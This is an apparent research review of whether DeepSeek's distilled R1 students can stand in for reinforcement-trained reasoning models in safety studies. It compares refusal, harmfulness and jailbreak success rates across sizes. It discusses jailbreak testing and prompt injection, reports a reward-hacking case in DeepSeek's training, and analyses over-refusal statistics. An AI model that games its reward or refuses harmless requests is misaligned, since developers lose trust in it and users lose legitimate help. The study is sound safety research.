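# Distilled reasoning models as stand-ins for reinforcement-trained ones in safety studies across model sizes

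## The R1-Distill models and why safety researchers use them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. This can range from fewer than a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) for a trivial sum to more than eighteen thousand for a hard competition problem, as the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. OpenAI launched the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) announced a rival, R1, on 20 January 2025, together with six smaller models called R1-Distill.

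The six models range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Safety researchers use them to test whether larger reasoning models refuse more harmful requests than smaller ones, or better resist users who try to trick them. But R1 learned to reason largely by trial and error, while the six smaller models learned by copying text that a larger model had written, and this difference might matter for safety.

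### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. An instruct model, such as DeepSeek-V3, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones.

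Much of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*, and adjusts the parameters to make the response more probable. Training minimises −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over every token of the response. Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model, the student, on responses written by a larger one, the teacher.

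*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) includes several of the responses that DeepSeek used as training data. One answers a problem that asks for the only positive whole number *n* for which *S*ₙ, the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots, is also a whole number. The response sets up the problem with calculus and reaches *S*ₙ = √(*n*⁴ + 289). It then contains a remark that this looks too simple, a check of the earlier steps, and the answer *n* = 12, which gives *S*ₙ = 145. A student model trained on this text learns to make each token of the response more likely, including the tokens that express doubt and recheck the steps, without ever attempting the problem itself.

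Reinforcement learning offers the model nothing to copy. The developer supplies a question whose answer a program can check, the model writes its own attempts, and the program rewards the attempts that succeed. This is reasoning RL. DeepSeek applied it on its own, with no supervised stage beforehand, to make a precursor of R1 called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt *i* earned a reward *r*ᵢ for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

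*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt has an advantage *A* of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, while limiting how far the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. What a model can learn this way therefore depends on what it can already sometimes do, which depends on its size.

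The method worked well on DeepSeek's large model. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, although nobody had given it examples of a model correcting itself.

Reasoning RL trains a model on its own text, which researchers call on-policy training. Distillation is off-policy because the text comes from another source.

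Neither of these procedures directly rewards safe behaviour. DeepSeek did that in a later stage of R1's reinforcement learning, in which some of the prompts tested for harm. The reward on those prompts came from a separate model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Training of this kind is safety RL. R1 went through both reasoning RL and safety RL, but the six students went through neither. Guo and colleagues report that they applied only supervised fine-tuning to the students and left reinforcement learning to other researchers, although they expected it to make the students considerably stronger.

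### The six students and their appeal

DeepSeek built four of the students from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. It fine-tuned all six on the same set of about 800,000 responses. The table gives their scores on the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, counting one attempt per problem.

| Student | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
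| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% |

Within each family, the larger students do better. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on the same AIME and was then OpenAI's main model without a built-in chain of thought. Researchers compare the models in a set like this as if size were the main difference between them. Such a set is called a size series or, informally, a ladder.

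The R1-Distill models appeal to safety researchers mostly for practical reasons. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, and their parameters are free to download. Researchers can therefore retrain a model or measure its internal activity, neither of which a paid web service normally permits. They can also read the full chain of thought to check whether a model that complied with a harmful request had recognised that it was harmful.

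Cost is another reason to use the distilled models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone took 512 specialised processors about 198 hours. By contrast, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, ran all their safety training on students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with two such processors, which a university group can afford. Running reasoning RL from scratch at six model sizes would be much harder to afford, so a ready-made series that already reasons well is attractive.

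Researchers still use the R1-Distill students long after stronger open models have appeared. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the Llama 8B and Qwen 32B students in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, a study of how compression affects safety. One reason they gave was the models' "widespread adoption within the research community". Each new paper on the students strengthens that reason by making them a more convenient point of comparison for the next. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, also included R1-Distill models in an audit that compared reasoning models with their instruct counterparts.

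### What the safety studies measure

Studies of these models look at three outcomes. Refusal means the model declines the request. Harmful output is a response containing material that could do damage, such as usable instructions for a crime. A jailbreak disguises a request, for instance inside a story, a code or a fake chain of thought, and jailbreak robustness is the model's ability to avoid harmful output despite the disguise.

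Researchers measure refusal as the share of prompts that a model declines. A high refusal rate is usually what the developer wanted on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it is a fault called over-refusal. Many studies therefore also test models on the harmless half of XSTest, which consists of questions that look dangerous but are not, such as how to kill a computer process. Training that reduces harmful responses can also greatly increase over-refusal. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to refuse immediately, without reasoning. Its share of harmful responses on one set of harmful prompts fell from 66% to 12%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5% to 84%.

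Researchers usually measure harmful output and jailbreak robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful response. Some subtract this rate from 1, as Kini and colleagues do for their safety score. The rate can be computed with or without a jailbreak, and the difference between the two results is one measure of robustness. In DeepSeek's tests of R1 without an outside filter, combining the company's own safety questions with a set of 2,232 jailbreak templates raised the rate of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 85.9%.

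It is tempting to treat a refusal rate and a harmfulness score as two views of one quantity, so that a model that refuses less must do more harm. DeepSeek's tests show otherwise. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 questions to several models and had GPT-4o sort each response into unsafe, safe or rejection, where "safe" meant a relevant answer with suitable cautions. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe responses 9.0% of the time and rejected 50.4% of the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the company Anthropic, was unsafe 10.7% of the time and rejected only 3.6%. On harm the two are nearly level. On refusal they could hardly be further apart, because Claude answered most of the questions safely where o1 declined. (Guo and colleagues suspect that a filter around o1 produced many of its rejections.)

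Incompetence can also keep a harmfulness score low, which is the more serious problem when comparing models of different sizes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response for harmfulness on a six-point scale. They split harmless responses into refusals and failed attempts, in which the model tried to comply but produced nothing of use. They then compressed each model's short-term store of the text so far. The Llama 8B student's average rating on one jailbreak test fell from 2.92 to 0.78, but its AIME score also fell, from 47% to 20%. Across the models they tested, this kind of compression made refusals rarer and failed attempts much more common, so harmfulness fell because the models lost ability, not because they became less willing to comply.

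Model size may well affect harmfulness scores in a similar way. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that scores 29% on the AIME is presumably also worse at writing a workable plan for a crime than a 32-billion-parameter student that scores 73%. If harmfulness scores rise with size, the larger students may be more willing to help with harmful requests, or they may only be better at it. A harmfulness score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but reporting the refusal rate as well helps to do so.

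Results also vary enough to matter with which text the judge reads and which judge is used. Kini and colleagues score only the final answer, because that is what a user receives. DeepSeek scored R1 both ways on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without the outside filter, R1's safety score was 58% with the chain of thought hidden and 35% with it included. *HarmBench* (2024) lists the judging methods of earlier studies, which range from reading by hand to searching for fixed strings of words. The string search counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the response fails to carry out the harmful request. Later studies mostly use a language model as judge, but Guo and colleagues found a 13-billion-parameter judge unreliable on HarmBench and replaced it with GPT-4o. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare,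 even when the papers tested the same student.

### The question

If a researcher runs all six R1-Distill students through the same harmful prompts, with one judge, and plots attack success rate against size, the plot shows how safety varies when models of different sizes imitate the same text. Readers could easily mistake this for how safety varies when models of different sizes undergo reinforcement learning, because people generally describe reasoning models that way, though it is unclear how many readers make this mistake. The abstract of *THINKSAFE* opens by attributing the performance of large reasoning models to reinforcement learning, but its experiments include students that had none. The model names add to the confusion. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) lists its test models as "DeepSeek-R1 7B, 8B, 32B", although R1 exists in only one size and the models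 of those sizes are the students. IBM's *DeepSeek*, an explainer for general readers, points out that the R1-Distill models are "fundamentally different from R1".

Kini and colleagues classify distillation and reinforcement learning as separate routes to a reasoning model. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that two open reasoning models may differ in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget all at once, so a difference in their results has no single obvious cause. The distilled series has an advantage here because models of every size are trained on the same text. If each model had learned from its own attempts instead, the training data would vary with size, because small and large models write different attempts and earn different rewards.

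Suppose we have a set of starting models of increasing size, where a starting model is the checkpoint, or saved version, from which distillation or reinforcement learning begins. Let *D*(*s*) be the safety of the model of size *s* after it has learned to imitate a fixed body of text from a larger teacher, and let *R*(*s*) be its safety after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with the same prompts and the same judge in both cases. Studies of the R1-Distill models estimate *D* at six sizes, though the starting models also differ in ways other than size. The question is what we can infer about *R* from *D*.

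For some purposes, *D* would have to match *R* closely, such as estimating how often a jailbreak will succeed against a reinforcement-trained model with 14 billion parameters. To support a claim that larger reasoning models are safer, *D* and *R* only need to slope in the same direction. Reinforcement learning can mean reasoning RL alone, as with R1-Zero, or reasoning RL and safety RL together, as with R1, so *R* could stand for at least two curves, and *D* might resemble only one of them.

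## What the training record says about the six models

A safety result from the R1-Distill series depends on which text the students were trained on and which models DeepSeek chose to fine-tune. *DeepSeek-R1* documents both, mostly in its supplement. The finished R1 generated none of the training text, and five of the six students began as base models, which had no refusal training for fine-tuning to remove. Both facts contradict what people often write about the series.

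### How DeepSeek trained the teacher

DeepSeek built R1 in four steps and called the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. It started from the output of R1-Zero, whose reasoning was accurate but hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt thousands of reasoning problems several times each and kept the attempts that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and annotators checked the results. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on this small collection, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data, produced Dev1. Dev1 followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero.

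Dev1 then went through reasoning RL, which produced the checkpoint Dev2. The rewards came from fixed rules, plus a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. Dev2's AIME score recovered to 74.0%. This round did not reward refusals or penalise harmful responses.

Next, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate several responses to each of a large set of reasoning problems and discarded the wrong ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This gave about 600,000 samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set, which produced Dev3. The six students were fine-tuned on the same text, so Dev3 is in effect a seventh student with 671 billion parameters. It has an advantage over the others, though, because Dev2, which generated the reasoning samples, was trained from the same base model.

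The last step was a second round of reinforcement learning, which turned Dev3 into R1. It ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and the two reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. The safety model, trained on the 106,000 labelled prompts, scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer. R1's safety RL therefore affected how it reasoned about harmful requests as well as how it answered them.

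This phase lasted only 400 steps. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier round, the phase would have covered only 12,800 questions of all kinds, although DeepSeek had 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training against a preference reward led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. In one run with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

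Comparing Dev3 with R1 would show how the final round of reinforcement learning affected safety at one model size. It would not isolate the effect of safety RL, because the round also included reasoning problems, but it would come closer than any comparison involving the students. The final round changed the AIME mathematics score only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%. It changed the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a rival's, much more, from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek's safety tables cover R1 and DeepSeek-V3 but not Dev3, and outside researchers cannot run the comparison themselves because DeepSeek's model card lists only R1-Zero, R1 and the six students for download.

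### The 804,745 samples

DeepSeek reports the number of samples in each domain and their average length. Multiplying the two gives each domain's share of the tokens.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |
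| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 100% |

The general samples make up more than a fifth of the set by number but only about 6% by length. If every token counted equally in training, maths and code supplied about 92% of what the students learned to reproduce. Any examples of how to handle a harmful request were almost certainly in the remaining 8% or so.

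The reasoning samples are very unlikely to have contained refusals, because DeepSeek kept only correct responses, and a refusal to solve a problem would not count as correct. Most of the checks used rules to compare the answer with a known one. For problems that rules could not grade, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge the response against the reference answer. It also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the roughly 600,000 examples that remained, a model did what it was asked to do, usually at great length.

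The table does not quite match DeepSeek's round figures. The four reasoning domains add up to 626,933 samples, not 600,000, and the general domain falls short of 200,000. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek counted its software-engineering samples, such as program repair and web development, as non-reasoning data when describing how it collected them but as code in the table. If so, around 25,000 of the code samples may have come from somewhere other than Dev2. This matters little for safety, but the table's domains are only an approximate guide to which source produced which samples.

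### Who wrote the training text

Most descriptions credit R1 with producing the students' training data. DeepSeek announced the students as "distilled from DeepSeek-R1", and its model card refers to samples "generated by DeepSeek-R1". The licence section of *deepseek deepseek r1*, the model's page on the cloud provider Novita AI, uses the vaguer phrase "curated with DeepSeek-R1", which is easier to defend. Researchers have followed DeepSeek's wording. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) describe "approximately 800K samples generated by DeepSeek-R1", although they otherwise carefully separate the students' training from R1's.

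Even the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* uses this shorthand in its distillation section, then refers readers to the section on the data. According to that section, the checkpoint from the first round of reinforcement learning, Dev2, generated the reasoning samples. R1 could not have written them, because DeepSeek used the same samples to train R1.

Some secondary accounts are more accurate. The Vector Institute's guide to *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the reasoning samples to R1 and the rest to DeepSeek-V3. A survey, *DeepSeek: Paradigm Shifts and Technical Evolution in Large AI Models* (2025), traces the 600,000 reasoning samples to the intermediate checkpoint.

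The distinction between the finished R1 and the checkpoint that wrote the students' reasoning samples is minor for mathematics. It does make one result less surprising, since the 32B student scored 72.6% on AIME, well below R1's 79.8% but close to the checkpoint's 74.0%. The distinction matters more for safety. If the finished R1 had written the training text, the students might have copied refusals shaped by safety RL, and testing them would have indirectly tested the effects of safety RL. This did not happen, because DeepSeek assembled the text before it applied safety RL, and it applied safety RL to a different model.

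For the general samples, DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data and, for some tasks, prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer. Human annotators checked the results. According to the survey, V3's fine-tuning data contained 1.5 million examples, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses to the non-reasoning prompts. The students therefore probably learned to write, translate and chat from at least two instruct models, neither of them a reasoning model.

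V3 may have been a better source of safe behaviour than R1. On DeepSeek's own safety questions, without the outside filter, V3 gave unsafe responses 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.2% for R1. But V3's responses could have made the students safer only if the general samples included harmful requests.

### Refusals in the general data

Guo and colleagues do not report whether the training data included refusals of harmful prompts. They list the general data as writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). Safety is not on the list, though harmful prompts could have been included under another heading, since V3's fine-tuning data was meant to prepare a model for use as a public chatbot. The three sample responses that DeepSeek prints are a solution to a maths problem, a coding exercise and a short poem about tentacles. DeepSeek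 did not release the dataset, so nobody outside the company can count the refusals.

Even if refusals were a small share of the training data, there could have been many of them. If one general sample in a hundred were a refusal, the students would have been trained on about 1,800 refusals, or 0.2% of the whole set. Their effect would also depend on whether they included reasoning. DeepSeek left out the chain of thought for simple prompts such as "hello" and included it for certain other tasks. Refusals without reasoning would teach a student to decline immediately, while refusals with reasoning would teach it to consider the request first. The record does not show which kind the students were trained on, if either.

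Indirect evidence suggests that the fine-tuning data contained at least one kind of refusal. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in R1, also tested all six students. Censored responses were rare, but one student refused a prompt about Tiananmen Square and introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant made by DeepSeek. Neither Alibaba nor Meta would have taught its model to say that, so the self-description almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data. The refusal may well have come from there too, and *R1dacted* considers it plausible that the distillation set included some censored samples. However, refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square is different from refusing to explain how to make a weapon, and this evidence does not show that the students were trained on examples of the latter.

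Yamaguchi and colleagues accurately write that no safety-specific training "is documented" for the students. Some safety examples may still have reached them by accident, in data that DeepSeek collected for other purposes.

### Starting models and learning rates

DeepSeek trained all six students on the same samples, but the models it started from were not equivalent. The table lists each student's starting model and initial learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

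| Student | Starting model | Type | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base, specialised in maths | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base, specialised in maths | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

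The remaining settings were nearly uniform. DeepSeek processed 64 samples per update, allowed up to 32,768 tokens of context, and gradually lowered each learning rate to a tenth of its initial value. It trained each model for two or three passes through the data but did not specify which models had the third. Each pass took about 12,600 updates, so some models may have had 50% more training than others.

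DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the Qwen 7B student in an experiment on language mixing, and on the 32B starting model to compare reinforcement learning with distillation, but neither run produced one of the six models.

Sources disagree about which models the six students started from. *DeepSeek-R1* and DeepSeek's model card agree on all six, and they are the sources to trust because DeepSeek did the training. Both list the starting models under "Base Model", which here means only the model DeepSeek built on, since one of the six is an instruct model. The paper's introduction also claims that the students outperform "their original instruction-tuned counterparts", which a reader could take to mean that the students were trained from those counterparts. NVIDIA's model card for one student, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, gives the starting model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.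 *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which tested all six students, names an instruct model as the starting point for every one.

Mistaking which model a student started from can change the conclusion of a safety study. DeepSeek trained the Qwen 14B student from the same base model that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the student never had the instruct model's safety training. Suppose the student complies with more harmful requests than the instruct model does. A researcher who believes the student began as the instruct model will wrongly conclude that distillation destroyed its safety training. The comparison shows how the two models differ, but not how much safety distillation removes. Only the 70B student began as an instruct model, so only in its case does comparing the two show what changed after distillation.

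A student trained from a base model may already have encountered refusals. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and suggest that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Alibaba and Meta also trained their base models on large amounts of text, which may have included chatbot refusals copied onto web pages. But exposure to some refusals influences a model much less than training it to refuse.

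### Comparing the sizes pair by pair

Six students make 15 possible pairs. Eight of these compare a Qwen model with a Llama model, so the model family changes along with the size. In four of the six pairs within the Qwen family, one student started from a maths-specialised model and the other from a general one. Only in the other two, the 1.5B with the 7B and the 14B with the 32B, did both students start from the same type of model.

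The 1.5B and 7B students cover the wider range of sizes. The 7B model is nearly five times as large as the 1.5B, and its learning rate was 20% lower. But its AIME score is almost double, so a rise in harmful output from the smaller model to the larger could simply reflect greater ability.

Differences in ability confound the comparison less for the 14B and 32B students, whose AIME scores are only about three points apart. Their learning rates are also close, the larger model's being 14% lower. This pair is probably the cleanest test of size in the series, but the larger model is only a little more than twice the size of the smaller, and a trend between them may not hold at 1.5 or 70 billion parameters.

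Of the four Qwen students, those up to 7B start from maths-specialised models and those from 14B up start from general ones. A jump in safety between 7B and 14B could therefore come from the extra parameters or from the different pretraining.

The Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students are almost the same size, so a difference between them mostly reflects the model family, the maths specialisation and the learning rate. Researchers can use that difference as a rough measure of how much these factors matter. If the difference is as large as those between small and large students, the series provides little evidence about the effect of size.

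The two Llama students differ almost ninefold in size, but they also differ in starting model and learning rate. The 70B student began from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, while the 8B student began from a base model of an earlier Llama version. The 70B student also had the lowest learning rate of the six, two-fifths of the 8B student's. A lower rate generally preserves more of the starting model's behaviour, and the 70B student's starting model was the only one of the six with trained refusals. If the 70B student refuses more often than the 8B student, size is only one possible reason.

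Using the same learning rate for every student would not have solved this, because larger models usually need lower rates to train stably. Even in this series, the rates do not strictly follow size, since the Llama 8B student had a lower rate than the Qwen 32B student. Hariri and colleagues warn that reasoning models can differ in several respects at once, so their warning applies within this series as well as between developers.

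A researcher who finds that safety improves with size across the six students should recalculate the trend without the 70B model. If the improvement disappears, the most likely explanation is that the 70B model started with safety training and the other five did not.

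## Safety test results across the six sizes

Five research teams published safety results in 2025 for at least five of the six students, and their findings differ on whether larger students are safer. Three teams found that larger students produced far less harmful output when asked for it plainly in English. A fourth found that size made almost no difference in responses to such requests. The fifth, testing in Chinese, found that harmful output fell with size up to 32 billion parameters and rose at 70 billion. When researchers added jailbreaks, the larger students often did worse than the smaller ones.

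### Plain requests in English

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested all six students and R1 on 310 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that break AI companies' usage policies. To choose a judge, they labelled 272 responses from six reasoning models by hand and compared four automatic judges with the labels. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed with the labels 88.2% of the time, HarmBench's judge 80.9%, and a search for stock refusal phrases 70.2%. They therefore used Llama-Guard to assess each chain of thought together with its answer.

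The share of safe responses was 19.2% for the 1.5B student, 36.4% for the 7B, 46.6% for the 8B, 42.8% for the 14B, 50.5% for the 32B and 55.3% for the 70B. R1 reached 84.7%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models within a family become safer as they grow, "from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to R1". The rise among the students is more convincing evidence for this than the jump from 55.3% to 84.7%, which cannot be attributed to size because R1 had reinforcement learning and the students did not. Even without the 70B model, the only student that started with safety training, the share still rises from 19.2% to 50.5%.

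Safety also depends on much besides size. The same test included two other reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, both built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Sky-T1 gave safe responses 51.4% of the time, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did so 97.1% of the time. Together with the distilled student of that size, they spanned about 47 percentage points, compared with 36 points between the smallest and largest students.

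Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, tested the five students up to 32B on StrongREJECT and three other sets of prompts, one of them made up of jailbreaks. The average share of safe responses rose with each increase in size, from 35.8% at 1.5B through 45.4%, 55.7% and 64.5% to 68.4% at 32B. The corresponding instruct models from Alibaba and Meta all scored between 80.7% and 88.0%, so the gap between student and instruct model shrank from 46 points at the smallest size to 20 at the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models already behave more safely because of more comprehensive pretraining and alignment. Pretraining is a plausible reason, but alignment can't be one because all five students began as base models.

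Both teams ran StrongREJECT with Llama-Guard as judge and had the models pick the most probable token at each step, so their results should nearly match. At 1.5B and 7B, they agree to within about a point. At 32B, Wang and colleagues report 74.1% safe responses and Jiang and colleagues report 50.5%, a gap far too large to be chance. One possible cause is that the teams gave Llama-Guard different parts of the models' output. If larger students more often discuss a harmful request at length and then refuse it, Llama-Guard will rate them less safe when its input includes the discussion than when it includes only the refusal. The two teams agree that safety rises with size but not on how steeply.

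A third team, using a different score, also found that larger models complied less with harmful requests. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rated responses to StrongREJECT from 0 for no compliance to 1 for full compliance. The average fell from 0.62 at 1.5B to 0.25 at 32B, with scores of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.30 at the sizes in between.

The pattern was different on HarmBench. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) put its requests directly to the same five students. The requests succeeded 34.4% of the time at 1.5B, 40.9% at 7B, 41.6% at both 8B and 14B, and 40.0% at 32B. The smallest student looks safest, and the other four are nearly equal.

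A quarter of HarmBench's text prompts ask for copyrighted material, which lowers these rates because the judge counts those as successes only if the response reproduces the protected text. The students' success rate on these prompts was 0.9% at 1.5B and zero at the larger sizes, so even a student that complied with every request would have scored only about 75% overall. Leaving these prompts out would raise the direct-request rates to roughly 46% at 1.5B and 53 to 55% at the larger sizes, without changing the order of the students.

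### Refusals

Zhang and colleagues also counted refusals by the same models and found that larger students refused less often, even though they complied less with StrongREJECT's harmful requests. On the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, the 1.5B and 7B students fully refused 35.5% of the time and the three larger ones about 25%. On harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the refusal rate fell from 78.2% at 1.5B to 49.6% at 32B.

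This is partly because the smallest student refuses indiscriminately. It fully refused 18.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, against 8.4% for the 7B student, 6.8% for the 8B and 4.8% for the two largest. Subtracting this rate from the refusal rate on unsafe prompts gives a rough measure of how well each student distinguishes unsafe prompts from harmless ones. From smallest to largest, the differences are 17.5, 27.1, 17.7, 19.7 and 21.7 points. By this measure, the decline with size disappears and there is no clear trend.

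The WildChat results are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues also took harmful prompts from WildChat, but had Llama-Guard judge whether each response was safe, and the share of safe responses rose with model size from 52.7% to 80.0%. The two results are compatible for the 32B student, which could have refused half the prompts and answered many of the rest harmlessly, but not obviously for the 1.5B student, which refused 78% of prompts in one study and gave unsafe responses to 47% in the other. The two teams drew different samples of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness. Some responses may also have contained harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, which one team would count as a refusal and the other as unsafe.

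### Results in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with two parts. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content. Open questions about discrimination and violations of social values test how it responds to such content. For the open questions, the researchers recorded each model's rates of refusal, responsible guidance and harmful output. The table compares each student with the instruct model that the study treats as its starting point.

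| Student | Accuracy, instruct model | Accuracy, student | Harm rate, instruct model | Harm rate, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50% | 54.44% | 15.77% | 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01% | 66.50% | 7.13% | 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | 69.18% | 76.45% | 3.67% | 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64% | 81.88% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68% | 82.13% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| Llama 70B | 87.43% | 82.58% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

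Harm fell with size among the students up to 32B, while their refusal rate stayed between 59.0% and 62.9%. The larger of these students were less harmful because they answered more safely when they did not refuse. At 70B, the refusal rate dropped to 55.1%.

The China Unicom study presents the instruct columns as "before distillation" and concludes that distillation generally degraded safety. Accuracy did fall at four sizes, rising only at 1.5B and 8B. However, only the 70B student began as an instruct model. In the other five rows, developers trained the two models separately from a base model. Suppose a base model scores *B*, its instruct version *I* and the student *S*. Then

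*I* − *S* = (*I* − *B*) − (*S* − *B*)

The table gives the left-hand side, which is 9.76 points at 14B. The effect of distillation is *S* − *B*, and calculating it requires testing the base model. For example, if distillation raised the 14B model's accuracy by 20 points and Alibaba's instruct training raised it by 30, the student would trail the instruct model even though distillation had improved it.

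The 70B row does show one model before and after distillation. Distillation lowered its accuracy at identifying risky content in a multiple-choice test by 4.85 points overall and by 14 points on questions about discrimination. But the model's own writing became somewhat safer, as its harm rate halved and its refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1%. The 70B student's high harm rate in Chinese also seems less surprising given that its starting model's rate was twice as high.

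R1's own scores can be calculated from the study's averages with and without it. R1 was about 71% accurate, less accurate than four of the students, but it refused about 68% of the open questions, more than any student, and gave harmful responses to under 1%. The students' refusal rates show no trend that would predict R1's. R1's safety RL may explain some of the difference, but R1 is also much larger and from another family.

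The researchers then fine-tuned all seven models on about 50,000 samples, a mixture of safety instructions and chain-of-thought reasoning. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, their refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and their harm rate fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. (The study's introduction reports an 18.39-point rise in refusals across all seven models, but its table shows 8.39.) Scores on maths, science and coding tests changed by a few points at most. Other teams also improved the students' safety with additional fine-tuning. A small amount of suitable data can therefore change the refusal rate more than the difference in size between the 1.5B and 32B students did.

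### The 70B student and its starting model

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70B student with Llama 3.3 70B in English. The largest of its tests, AIR-Bench, draws on government regulations and company policies. The others covered cyberattacks, malicious code, phishing, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model processes.

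| Test | Number of prompts | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, safe responses | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Cyberattack requests, safe responses | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Malicious code execution, safe responses | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations, safe conversations | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks, attack success | 810 | 82.1% | 74.6% |
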